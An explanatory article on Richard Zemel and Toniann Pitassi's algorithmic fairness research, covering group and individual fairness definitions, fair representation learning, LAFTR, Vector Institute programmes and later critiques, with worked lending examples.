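# Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and algorithmic fairness research at the Vector Institute

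## The researchers, the Vector Institute and the move to Columbia

Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi are computer scientists at Columbia University. With colleagues at the University of Toronto and Microsoft Research, they wrote some of the earliest papers to treat fairness as a mathematical property of a machine-learning system, something a programmer can define, measure and train for. Zemel works on machine learning. Pitassi's main field is computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or randomness a problem inherently requires. Both spent most of their careers in Toronto, where Zemel helped found the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit centre for AI research, in 2017.

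They studied how software can learn unfair decisions from its training data. A bank that wants software to screen loan applications will often train it to match its staff's decisions on old applications. If loan officers turned down creditworthy women more often than equally creditworthy men, those refusals count as correct answers in training, and the software that fits the data best will repeat them. When the University of Toronto announced his industrial research chair in 2018, Zemel cited loan approvals and the length of prison sentences as examples. He wanted systems to be accurate on the historical data, "but not completely".

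A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as gender or age, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Deleting it from the data rarely prevents unfair decisions, because other columns carry the same information. A graduation year reveals an applicant's age almost exactly. Postcodes and first names often point to ethnicity, and a gap in employment is some evidence of gender. Software can still combine the remaining columns and arrive at much the same refusals. Deletion also makes unfairness harder to detect, since an auditor who doesn't know which applicants are women can't compare their refusal rate with men's.

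### Two definitions of a fair lender

If deletion is not enough, someone has to specify what the software's decisions should look like. Group fairness covers requirements that compare outcomes or error rates between groups, and two versions recur in the literature.

Demographic parity, which the early papers call statistical parity, requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires two error rates, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, to each be the same across groups. In lending, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and the false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers who are refused one.

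Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that the lender can foresee perfectly who will repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Loans from a perfectly accurate lender | 80 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no mistakes in either group, but it fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. To reach parity while still making 130 loans, it would have to approve 65 people in each group. It would refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid, a false negative rate of about 19%, and lend to 15 people in group B who will default, a false positive rate of 30%.

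The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, the group's approval rate is *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate. If both groups have the same two error rates, the gap between their approval rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). When repayment rates differ, that gap closes only if the two error rates add up to one, which means the lender approves good and bad risks equally often. In that case, the lender can satisfy both definitions only if its decisions are no better than a (possibly weighted) coin toss at telling good risks from bad ones.

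Which definition is better depends a good deal on what outcome was recorded. Equalized odds treats that outcome as the truth. This may be reasonable if the outcome is repayment, although no bank knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the outcome is a loan officer's approval, software that copies every decision, including the prejudiced refusals, has an error rate of zero in both groups and passes. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, which protects it against a biased record but also means it ignores real differences in repayment.

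### From Toronto to New York

Neither researcher began with questions like these. Zemel earned a bachelor's degree in history and science at Harvard in 1984 and a doctorate at Toronto in 1994. According to *Dr. Richard Zemel*, an award profile from the Canadian AI association (CAIAC), the doctoral work involved autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their inputs and in doing so find a useful way to re-encode them. Zemel then held postdoctoral posts at the Salk Institute and Carnegie Mellon and a position at the University of Arizona before returning to Toronto in 2000. Pitassi completed a doctorate at Toronto in 1992 and became known for work on proof complexity, the study of how long the proof of a logical truth has to be, and communication complexity, the study of how much information several parties must exchange to compute something together. Columbia University lists privacy,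 fairness and reproducibility among Pitassi's other interests, under the foundations of machine learning.

Their two best-known fairness papers predate Vector by several years. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) proposed a formal definition of treating similar people similarly, and *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) gave a method for re-encoding data to hide group membership. Both came out of Toronto and Microsoft Research, where co-author Cynthia Dwork then worked. CAIAC calls the 2012 paper Zemel's, but it has five authors (Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Zemel). They are listed alphabetically, as is customary in theoretical computer science, so Zemel's position at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

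Vector opened in March 2017, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2017). The governments of Canada and Ontario fund it, along with corporate sponsors, whose founding members include five large Canadian banks. Zemel was a co-founder and the first research director. Sources disagree about when he became research director. CAIAC gives 2017, while his Columbia University faculty profile, *Richard Zemel*, gives 2018 to 2021. The earlier date looks right, because when Garth Gibson was announced as Vector's first president in the autumn of 2017, the University of Toronto's *Vector Institute names its first president* already described Zemel as research director.

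Vector's name appears on the fairness papers of 2018 and 2019. Zemel's publication list at the University of Toronto has five fairness papers that he co-wrote with Pitassi between 2018 and 2020, on subjects ranging from data passed to unknown users to the long-run effects of lending decisions. David Madras is the first author of three and Elliot Creager of the other two. Both were doctoral students in Toronto at the time, so much of what people loosely call Zemel and Pitassi's work from the Vector years is also the work of these students.

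In 2021 both professors moved to Columbia, Zemel at first on leave from Toronto. Pitassi joined the theory and machine learning groups. Zemel now directs ARNI, a US National Science Foundation institute for artificial and natural intelligence based at Columbia. ARNI focuses on the connection between AI systems and the brain rather than on fairness, though Zemel's Columbia profile still lists a strong interest in algorithmic fairness.

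Both kept their connection with Toronto after the move. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists them among its 57 Faculty Members and as holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which come with five years of research funding. The report also lists Shai Ben-David of the University of Waterloo, a critic of fair representations.

Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, succeeded Zemel as research director, on an interim basis in August 2021 and permanently a year later (Vector Institute, *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director*, 2022). Daniel Roy became co-director in 2023 and later research director. Pascal Poupart has been interim research director since January 2026.

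### Vector among fairness researchers

Vector's most visible service to the field came just before Zemel left, with the 2021 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), the main meeting for computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study these questions. It was due to take place in Toronto before the pandemic moved it online. CAIAC credits Zemel as its General Chair, but Zemel shared the role with Madeleine Clare Elish and William Isaac, according to their joint welcome in the proceedings of ACM FAccT (2021). Four separate program chairs and a committee of 232 chose the papers, accepting 82 of 328 submissions. The conference had received 162 submissions two years earlier.

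Vector's own researchers had at least two papers on the conference programme, which the institute described in *Co-led by Vector Research Director Richard Zemel, ACM FAccT Conference* (2021). Both concern differential privacy, a guarantee that a computation's result will barely change if any one person's record is added or removed. Victoria Cheng and colleagues examined a proposal to repair skewed datasets by generating artificial records under this guarantee, and found that existing generators could not keep the data useful, private and fair at the same time. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues trained health care models under the same guarantee and found that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. This is fairly intuitive, because the guarantee limits how much a model can learn from any single record, and a small group has few records. Neither Zemel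 nor Pitassi was an author of either paper, so fairness research at Vector already extended beyond their own work.

In February 2021, Vector launched Bias in AI, a five-week online course for small and medium-sized firms, with money from the National Research Council of Canada. The Vector Institute (2021) announced that the first round had filled before it began. Woods (2022), in *Bias in AI Program*, counted only 18 participants from six companies in the early 2022 round.

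For its project, Armilla, a firm that checks other companies' models, examined whether an employer was distributing promotions fairly between men and women. EthicalAI, a consultancy, generated variations on photographs of faces to add more examples of the types that were rare in a dataset. Participants told Woods that the course had been valuable, but the article is on Vector's own website and includes no evidence about whether the firms' products later treated anyone differently.

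Training researchers may have mattered more. CAIAC credits Zemel with supervising 19 doctoral graduates and 8 postdoctoral researchers over his whole career, in fairness and other subjects. Creager is the clearest example of someone continuing the work locally. Now at the University of Waterloo, Creager is a Vector Faculty Affiliate and one of nine people from the Vector community in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme.

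### Fairness work at Vector in 2025 and 2026

The fairness papers of the 2010s dealt with classifiers, which take a row of facts about a person and return a yes or a no. Much of the recent fairness work by Vector's own staff concerns a different kind of system. *HumaniBench* (Raza, 2025) evaluates large multimodal models, which take in images and text together and answer in words. Fairness is one of the benchmark's seven principles, along with ethics, understanding, reasoning, language inclusivity, empathy and robustness. *When AI Meets Human Matters* (Raza and Chatrath, 2025) presents the benchmark as a complement to tests of accuracy and speed. According to the annual report, the team found biases in nearly all leading models, especially concerning age, race and language.

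Raval, Narayanan and colleagues take up the last of these in *LinguaMark*. Their benchmark has 6,875 image-text pairs in 11 languages, covering five social attributes, and they score each model's answers for bias, relevance and faithfulness. A model that answers fairly in English and badly in another language is unfair to the speakers of that language. Demographic parity and equalized odds were not designed to detect this kind of unfairness, because there is no favourable decision to count and often no single correct answer against which to define an error.

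On June 30, 2026, Vector released UnBias-Plus, a free tool that flags biased wording in English text, explains why it is biased and proposes a neutral version. For a clinical note that reads "noncompliant patient refused medication", the tool might suggest "patient declined medication" (Vector Institute, 2026). Vector recommends it for editing and for cleaning the text used to train other models. That could plausibly help where a model picks up a prejudice from the wording itself. It would not help the bank at the start of this section, whose data might contain no offensive words and still record thousands of unfair refusals. The tool also does not check whether a statement is true.

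CyclOps, which Vector built for hospitals, is closer to the older tradition. It evaluates a clinical model's fairness and detects when new patient data start to differ from the data used to build the model. Combining the two checks makes sense because error rates that match across groups in one population may not match in another. Version 2.0 of Vector's Health AI Implementation Toolkit, a guide for clinical settings, includes CyclOps.

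### The 2023 award and the question of priority

*Learning Fair Representations* won the 2023 Test of Time award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), ten years after it appeared there. The program chairs wrote in ICML's *Test-of-Time Award* (2023) that the paper "played an influential role in creating what is now a well established subfield" and that it introduced a broader machine-learning community to several notions of fairness. Columbia's computer science department went further in its notice of the award, saying that the paper "established the subfield".

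The difference matters because others had been working on the problem for years. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished bias that a system takes over from society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only in use, for example when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind. They also argued that freedom from bias should be one of the standards for judging a system's quality. Their analysis was conceptual, illustrated with real systems such as airline reservation software, and it contained no learning algorithm.

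Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini brought the question to data mining in *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2008). They extracted rules from credit records and measured how much the chance of refusal rose when a rule also mentioned a protected group. If a bank refuses 20% of applicants from a city and 60% of applicants from a minority in that city, the ratio is three, and a regulator can set a limit on that ratio. Five years before the ICML paper, they also formally analysed indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral item such as a neighbourhood stands in for the group, so deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination.

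In *Classifying Without Discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders then proposed correcting the training data by changing some of its labels before learning. Their method ranks people by how likely they are to get the favourable decision. It changes refusals to acceptances for the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group, and an equal number of acceptances to refusals for the lowest-ranked accepted members of the favoured group, until the two groups' acceptance rates match. An ordinary classifier then trains on the altered data. This makes demographic parity a training goal. Zemel and colleagues used a method of Kamiran and Calders as a baseline in their 2013 experiments.

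Columbia's version is therefore too strong. By 2013 researchers had a taxonomy of bias, a way to measure it in data and at least one algorithm for reducing it. The ICML chairs' wording is still reasonable, because a paper could influence a wider machine-learning audience despite this earlier work, much of which had appeared in places that audience did not read closely. Their judgement also covered only papers from ICML 2013, so they did not have to compare the winner with the work of Pedreschi or Kamiran, or with *Fairness Through Awareness*, which Zemel, Pitassi and Dwork had published at a theory conference the year before.

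## From similar treatment to learned fair representations

Demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups, so a system can satisfy them while treating particular people badly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the manuscript of the 2012 conference paper, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that individuals who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar decisions, a requirement now called individual fairness.

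Their main example is credit card advertising. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal described how a tracking network called [x+1] used people's browsing, location and shopping to sort them into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences". Capital One then used each visitor's group to choose which credit card to show them. The danger is steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

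Dwork and colleagues divide the work between two parties. The data owner, here the ad network, holds people's data and is trusted. The vendor, here Capital One, wants to make decisions about those people and need not be trusted. The vendor specifies its loss from each possible decision, and the data owner sorts people into categories in a way that keeps this loss as low as fairness allows. If the vendor then uses only the categories, its decisions cannot violate the fairness guarantee.

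### Similar people, similar chances

The guarantee depends on a similarity metric, *d*, which gives every pair of people a distance between 0 (alike for this task) and 1 (as different as possible). Write *M*(*x*) for person *x*'s chances of each decision, and *D* for the difference between two people's chances. A rule is individually fair if, for every pair,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

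For a yes-or-no decision, *D* is the gap between the two probabilities of a yes. If *d* = 0.1 and a lender approves *x* with probability 0.7, it must approve *y* with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The paper also offers a stricter *D*, based on ratios and taken from differential privacy, which would narrow that range to between about 0.67 and 0.73.

The use of probabilities matters because a lender that gives only firm answers must treat *x* and *y* identically whenever their distance is below 1, and the same goes for *y* and the next similar person. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people's data vary continuously, without gaps, the only firm yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. A bank with a fixed credit score cut-off would have to replace it with a probability of approval that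 rises gradually with the score, so chance would decide the outcome for applicants near the old cut-off.

Many rules satisfy the condition. The data owner finds the one with the lowest expected loss for the vendor by solving a linear program, a standard kind of problem that involves minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Here the sum to minimise is the vendor's expected loss, the unknowns are each person's chances of each decision, and every pair of people adds limits.

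Suppose a lender expects to gain $10 by lending to *x* and to lose $4 by lending to *y*, and *d* is again 0.1. Without the fairness condition, it would approve *x* and refuse *y*. The most profitable fair rule approves *x* for certain and *y* with probability 0.9, for an expected profit of $6.40. If lending to *y* would lose $12, the most profitable fair rule refuses *y* and approves *x* with probability only 0.1. Both rules are individually fair because the condition limits only the difference between *x*'s and *y*'s approval probabilities.

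### Why equal approval rates are not enough

Dwork and colleagues objected that a firm can satisfy demographic parity and still discriminate. If it must interview minority candidates at the same rate as everyone else, it can deliberately invite unqualified ones, reject them, and cite the results as a reason not to interview minority candidates in future. Individual fairness, with a sensible metric, forbids this because a strong minority candidate must have nearly the same chance of an interview as an equally strong majority candidate.

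Not knowing which group someone belongs to can do similar damage. In another of the paper's examples, the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who looks for economics students everywhere will pick the wrong people from the first community, even if it selects from both groups at equal rates. The employer has to know which community a candidate comes from to avoid this mistake.

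Individual fairness sometimes leads to demographic parity. In the earlier loan example, 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. Suppose the distance between two applicants is 0 if both would repay or both would default, and 1 otherwise. If each member of A is paired with a member of B so that the total distance is as small as possible, then of every 100 pairs, 50 contain two repayers, 20 contain two defaulters, and 30 contain a repayer from A and a defaulter from B. The average distance is therefore 0.3.

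Dwork and colleagues prove that this average, the Earthmover distance between the groups, equals the largest gap in approval rates that a rule satisfying the condition can produce. Here it is 30 percentage points, the same gap the perfectly accurate lender produced. If the metric put repayers and defaulters only 0.2 apart, the largest possible gap would be 6 points. So similar treatment guarantees near parity only when the groups are close under the metric.

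For groups that are far apart, the paper describes a way to impose parity called fair affirmative action. The data owner matches each member of the disadvantaged group with a random mix of people from the other group, keeping the distances small, and gives that member the decisions they would receive. Similar people are still treated similarly within each group, but not always across groups.

### Who decides who is similar?

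Changing one distance from 1 to 0.2 cut the permitted gap by four-fifths. Most of the moral judgment therefore lies in choosing the metric, which the 2012 theory takes as given. Ben-David and colleagues, three of whom are at Vector, write that the theory "outsources" the question of what is fair.

Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to a metric "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They expected a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one, with the public free to criticise and refine it. As starting points they mentioned credit scores and a cardiology system that finds similar patients. Neither helps much, because credit scores can reflect past discrimination and a medical system is unlikely to contain judgements about fairness. The amount of work is also a problem, since a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs to compare.

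Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that similar treatment cannot be the definition of fairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but its capable applicants can still complain. Fleisher also compares two admissions systems that both use race. One has learned from a history of discrimination to prefer white applicants. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they typically have less access to test preparation. A designer can write down a metric that makes either system individually fair. To choose between those metrics, the designer must already know which use of race is fair, which the definition was supposed to determine.

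Another of Fleisher's arguments seems weaker, because it depends on ranking people, which a metric for individual fairness does not have to do. In the example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be exactly as far from the ideal student as Claire was before the retest, and exactly as far as Claire is after it, which is impossible because Claire has moved closer. But a metric could put Bridget at a distance of 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retest. Their chances would then have to stay close, and no contradiction follows, although someone would still have to justify the choice of 0.05.

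Dwork and colleagues had suggested that machine learning could partly automate the choice of metric. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, replies that a program that learns the metric could be unfair. Checking it for individual fairness would require another metric, and so on without end. Equally accurate programs may also produce very different metrics. Eva would rather compare groups, and require the gap between their average risk scores to equal the gap between their actual rates of the outcome. This avoids the need for a metric but, like equalized odds, assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

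These objections succeed against individual fairness as a definition but are less serious for its use as a check. Once people have agreed on the distances, a computer can apply their judgement consistently to half a million pairs, which Fleisher accepts could be useful. A rejected applicant could also take evidence of a violation to a tribunal by pointing to a similar person who got a different answer. Ben-David and colleagues regard such evidence as the distinguishing feature of an individual notion of fairness, but they object that the 2012 condition does not identify which of the two people was wronged.

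### Learning the metric from people's judgements

Dwork and colleagues had asked how many questions a panel of experts would need to answer before a computer could reconstruct their metric. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) answers this for an idealised judge who has no explicit biases and never gives inconsistent answers. Saying whether applicant A is more like B or C is easier than putting a number on how different two applicants are. Ilvento therefore picks one representative person, uses comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from that person, and asks the judge for numerical distances at only a few points in the ordering. For 1,000 people and a precision of 0.1, this takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons and ten numerical answers.

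The method then estimates the distance between two people as the difference between their distances from the representative. Apart from rounding, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a rule that is fair under the estimate is also fair under the true metric. But the estimate can be far too small. If two very different people are equally far from the representative, their estimated distance is zero, and the lender must treat them identically. Using several representatives reduces the problem.

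Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, need only a small random sample of pairs with noisy similarity scores, and they assume nothing about the metric's form. In exchange, they guarantee only that similar subpopulations receive similar treatment on average, for a large collection of overlapping subpopulations chosen in advance. Two similar individuals may still be treated differently.

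Other researchers study settings where a regulator recognises unfair decisions but can't state a metric. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, designed an algorithm whose fairness violations grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They assume a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after reweighting and mixing the attributes. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, dropped that assumption and still showed that the share of decisions that are violations shrinks over time.

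Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) may ask the most realistic questions so far, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They use only the easy kind of question and allow for mistaken answers, which are most likely when the two distances are nearly equal. If the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, their estimate approaches it as the number of people grows. They write that the difficulty of obtaining a metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness, 14 years after the idea was published.

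Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but shared prejudices don't. Fleisher worries that human judges are often biased in the same direction, in which case collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of a prejudiced metric.

It also matters who is asked to judge fairness. Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people for fairness judgements about pairs of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They warned against drawing policy conclusions from the answers, because the participants were not affected by the risk scores, and suggested inmates as more relevant judges. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, used similar data but ranked defendants within each group and linked people with similar ranks in different groups. This follows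 one rationale for affirmative action that Dwork and colleagues had described, which treats the strongest members of two groups as similar. It also makes the contestable assumption that differences between the groups should not count.

Communities may disagree about which people should be treated similarly. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, considers five people with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One standard requires the first and second person's scores to be within 0.05 of each other, and likewise the third and fourth. Another requires this of the second and third, and of the fourth and fifth. A designer can satisfy either standard alone by moving each score by at most 0.1. A designer who doesn't yet know which will apply, and so satisfies both, must fit all five scores into a range of 0.2 and move the end scores by 0.4. Shah also notes that if every community only compares its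 own members, a system could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a 1.

### Learning Fair Representations

Olson and colleagues observe that learning a Mahalanobis distance amounts to finding new coordinates for people in which ordinary distance is the right measure. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) had tried something similar in *Learning Fair Representations*, which later won the ICML award. Its five authors wanted to remove two obstacles in the earlier framework: someone had to supply the metric, and the linear program produced decisions for a fixed list of people, with no procedure for new applicants.

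They also wanted to achieve group and individual fairness together. Many researchers treat these as competing goals, but Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict rests on a misconception.

The method replaces each person's data with a description in terms of a few prototypes. A prototype is an invented person with values for the same attributes as the real people, such as income and education. The program measures the distance from a real person to each prototype as a weighted sum of squared differences between their attributes. It then turns the distances into shares that add up to one, and these shares are the person's representation. The share for prototype *k* is exp(−distance to *k*), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the prototypes. If there are only two prototypes, someone at distance 1 from the first and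 distance 2 from the second belongs about 73% to the first and 27% to the second.

Each prototype also has a prediction between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a loan will be repaid. A person's score is the average of these predictions, weighted by the shares.

At the start, the prototypes and predictions are guesses. The program adjusts them, along with the attribute weights, to make a single number as small as possible:

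*L* = *A*z·*L*z + *A*x·*L*x + *A*y·*L*y.

*L*z measures unfairness. For each prototype, the program finds the absolute difference between the two groups' average shares, then adds up these differences. *L*x measures lost information. The program tries to rebuild each person's original data by blending the prototypes according to that person's shares, and adds up the squared errors. *L*y measures wrong predictions, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The three *A*s are weights that the designer chooses.

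The terms conflict. Giving everyone identical shares would bring *L*z to zero, but it would also make the representation useless and *L*x and *L*y large.

Suppose there are two prototypes, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. The average share of the first prototype is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The average shares of the second prototype are then 0.3 and 0.7, so *L*z = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The first group's average score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the second group's is 0.38, a gap of 0.24. If training makes the average shares the same in both groups, their average scores will also be the same.

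This would hold whatever the two predictions were. A data owner can therefore equalise the groups' average shares once and give the representation to many vendors. Each vendor can attach its own predictions to the prototypes, and the groups' average scores will match as long as the vendor's scores are weighted sums of the shares.

### What the experiments measured

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

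| Dataset | People | Attributes | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

"Learning Fair Representations" compared its method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a penalty for unfairness, and the relabelling method of Kamiran and Calders. The new method reached very low discrimination on all three datasets while keeping fairly high accuracy. Relabelling did well on the Adult dataset but much worse on the larger Health dataset. The penalty method was steadier but did not match the new one overall.

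Zemel, Pitassi and their colleagues tested individual fairness by checking whether people received similar scores to their nearest neighbours in the data. Their method did best on every dataset. But "nearest" means similar in recorded attributes, and nobody had judged whether those attributes ought to count. The learned attribute weights have the same limitation. On Adult, for instance, the program gave "never married" more weight for women than for men because that helped reduce *L*. The weights define a kind of metric, but they do not resolve the moral question that the 2012 paper left open.

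On the Adult dataset, men's and women's average shares of any prototype differed by at most 0.27 percentage points. A simple predictor was also much worse at recovering the sensitive attribute from the shares than from the original data.

Another test on Adult simulated a second vendor using the representation for a different purpose. The researchers removed age from the data, learned a representation for predicting income, and then used the shares to predict age. Compared with a predictor trained on the original attributes, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination between men and women fell by more than 97%. The fall in discrimination is roughly what one would expect from the algebra, because the second predictor also used a weighted sum of the shares.

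### What equal averages leave visible

In all these tests, discrimination meant the difference between the groups' average scores. A bank usually lends to people whose scores exceed a threshold, so equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates.

A hypothetical example, which is not in the paper, shows that equal average shares can still lead to unequal decisions. It uses the same two prototypes, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first group, half the people have a 0.9 share of the first prototype and half have a 0.1 share. In the second group, everyone has a 0.5 share. The average share is 0.5 in both groups, so *L*z is zero and the average scores are equal. The individual scores are 0.74 and 0.26 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A vendor who accepts scores above 0.6 takes half of the first group and nobody from the second. The vendor can also identify every person's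 group from their shares.

The paper's argument that the representation hides the sensitive attribute does hold if the vendor sees less. Suppose the data owner uses each person's shares as probabilities, draws one prototype at random, and reveals only that prototype. Half of each group would then draw the first prototype, and the vendor would learn nothing about group membership from the draw. But results would depend more on chance, since someone with a 0.9 share of the first prototype would still draw the second one time in ten. The test with the second vendor, however, used the full list of shares. Later researchers tested how much a determined vendor can recover from such representations and proved limits on what any such representation can guarantee.

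Dwork and colleagues had already warned in 2011 that even a random draw protects only the groups the designer thought to compare. Suppose the sensitive attribute is being HIV-positive, and a tenth of HIV-positive people have AIDS. A data owner could put everyone with AIDS into one category, together with a tenth of HIV-negative people. Membership of the category would then reveal nothing about whether someone is HIV-positive, but an advertiser who refused to deal with that category would still turn away every person with AIDS.

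## Can a representation keep unknown users fair?

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues hoped that a data owner could re-encode people's data once, pass on the result, and so "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Researchers still describe the goal this way. In *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning* (2025), De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues write that any prediction model built on a fair representation is expected to be fair. This is a large promise because the data owner may not know who will use the representation, what they will predict, or which people they will make decisions about.

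The 2013 method could not keep unknown users fair, because a vendor could still separate the groups with a threshold even when their average shares were equal. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel proposed LAFTR, a method with a proof that covers every possible vendor. All four listed Vector as an affiliation.

### Training against an adversary

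Madras and colleagues consider two kinds of vendor. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care about fairness, while an adversarial vendor wants to discriminate. LAFTR trains the data owner's encoder alongside stand-ins for both kinds of vendor, using four neural networks.

| Network | Task |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns a person's data into a representation, which is a list of numbers |
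| Classifier | Predicts an outcome from the representation, as an indifferent vendor would |
| Decoder | Rebuilds the original data from the representation and the sensitive attribute |
| Adversary | Guesses the sensitive attribute from the representation, as an adversarial vendor would |

The decoder receives the sensitive attribute separately, so the representation does not have to contain it. Training revolves around a single number:

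*L* = α·*L*C + β·*L*Dec + γ·*L*Adv.

*L*C is the classifier's error, *L*Dec is the decoder's error, *L*Adv is the adversary's score, and the designer chooses the three weights. The encoder, classifier and decoder take a small step that lowers *L*, then the adversary takes a step that raises it, and they keep alternating. This is a min-max problem. After training, the data owner keeps only the encoder.

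For demographic parity, the adversary's score is 1 minus its error rate in the first group minus its error rate in the second. Perfect guesses score 1 and coin tosses score 0. Counting the groups separately matters when one is much larger. If 90% of people belong to one group, an adversary that always guesses that group is right 90% of the time, but it scores 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, as it should, because its guesses don't use the representation.

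For the proof, suppose a vendor's classifier approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An adversary can copy it by guessing A for everyone it approves and B for everyone else. The copy misclassifies 40% of each group, so it scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which equals the classifier's parity gap. An adversary can copy any classifier this way, and the best possible adversary scores at least as high as the copy. So if the encoder holds the best adversary's score to 0.05, no vendor's classifier can have a parity gap of more than 5 percentage points, whatever it predicts and wherever the vendor sets its threshold.

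A similar proof covers equalized odds. The adversary also receives the true outcome, and its best score limits the sum of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

Training produces one particular adversary, which may not be the best one. If it scores 0.05 and a better one could score 0.4, a vendor could produce a gap of 40 points without the data owner suspecting it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that an owner with a weak adversary will underestimate unfairness. In their paper *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) found that this happens in practice. They ran adversarial training 100 times on an artificial dataset, and it rarely hid the attribute completely. Several adversarial methods also failed against types of adversary not used in training, such as larger networks.

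### Ten medical predictions

Madras and colleagues tested whether LAFTR's protection carries over to new tasks, using insurance and medical records of over 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health dataset. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. They trained the encoder against an equalized odds adversary, with an index of the patient's risk of death as the outcome, then froze the encoder. They then trained new classifiers on the representation, without regard for fairness, to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for each of ten common groups of conditions.

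Unfairness here means the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR reduced it by about 20% on average compared with a model trained directly on the data, and gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. The paper's task-by-task figures, however, average out to a reduction of about 40%. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations they tested.

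The test results also favor giving the adversary the representation itself. When the adversary received only the classifier's predictions and the true outcomes, the new classifiers were on average about as unfair as those built on a representation trained with no fairness goal.

These improvements fall short of the promised guarantee. On LAFTR's worst task, the two gaps still added up to 44 percentage points. A separate model also predicted patients' age group from the representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% from always guessing the larger group. Some ability to predict age is expected, because equalized odds allows a representation to reveal age to the extent that age is related to the outcome.

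Accuracy is a poor measure of a leak when one group is so much larger, so a result two points above guessing may not mean the leak is small. A model that identified 8% of the smaller group and made no mistakes about the larger one would be about 76% accurate, and a vendor who copied its predictions would produce a parity gap of 8 points. A model that was right about 76% of each group would be just as accurate, but copying its predictions would produce a gap of 52 points.

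### A removable part for each attribute

With LAFTR, the data owner must choose the sensitive attribute before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues, again including Pitassi and Zemel, tried to postpone that choice in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019). Their Flexibly Fair VAE builds on the variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose code is partly random.

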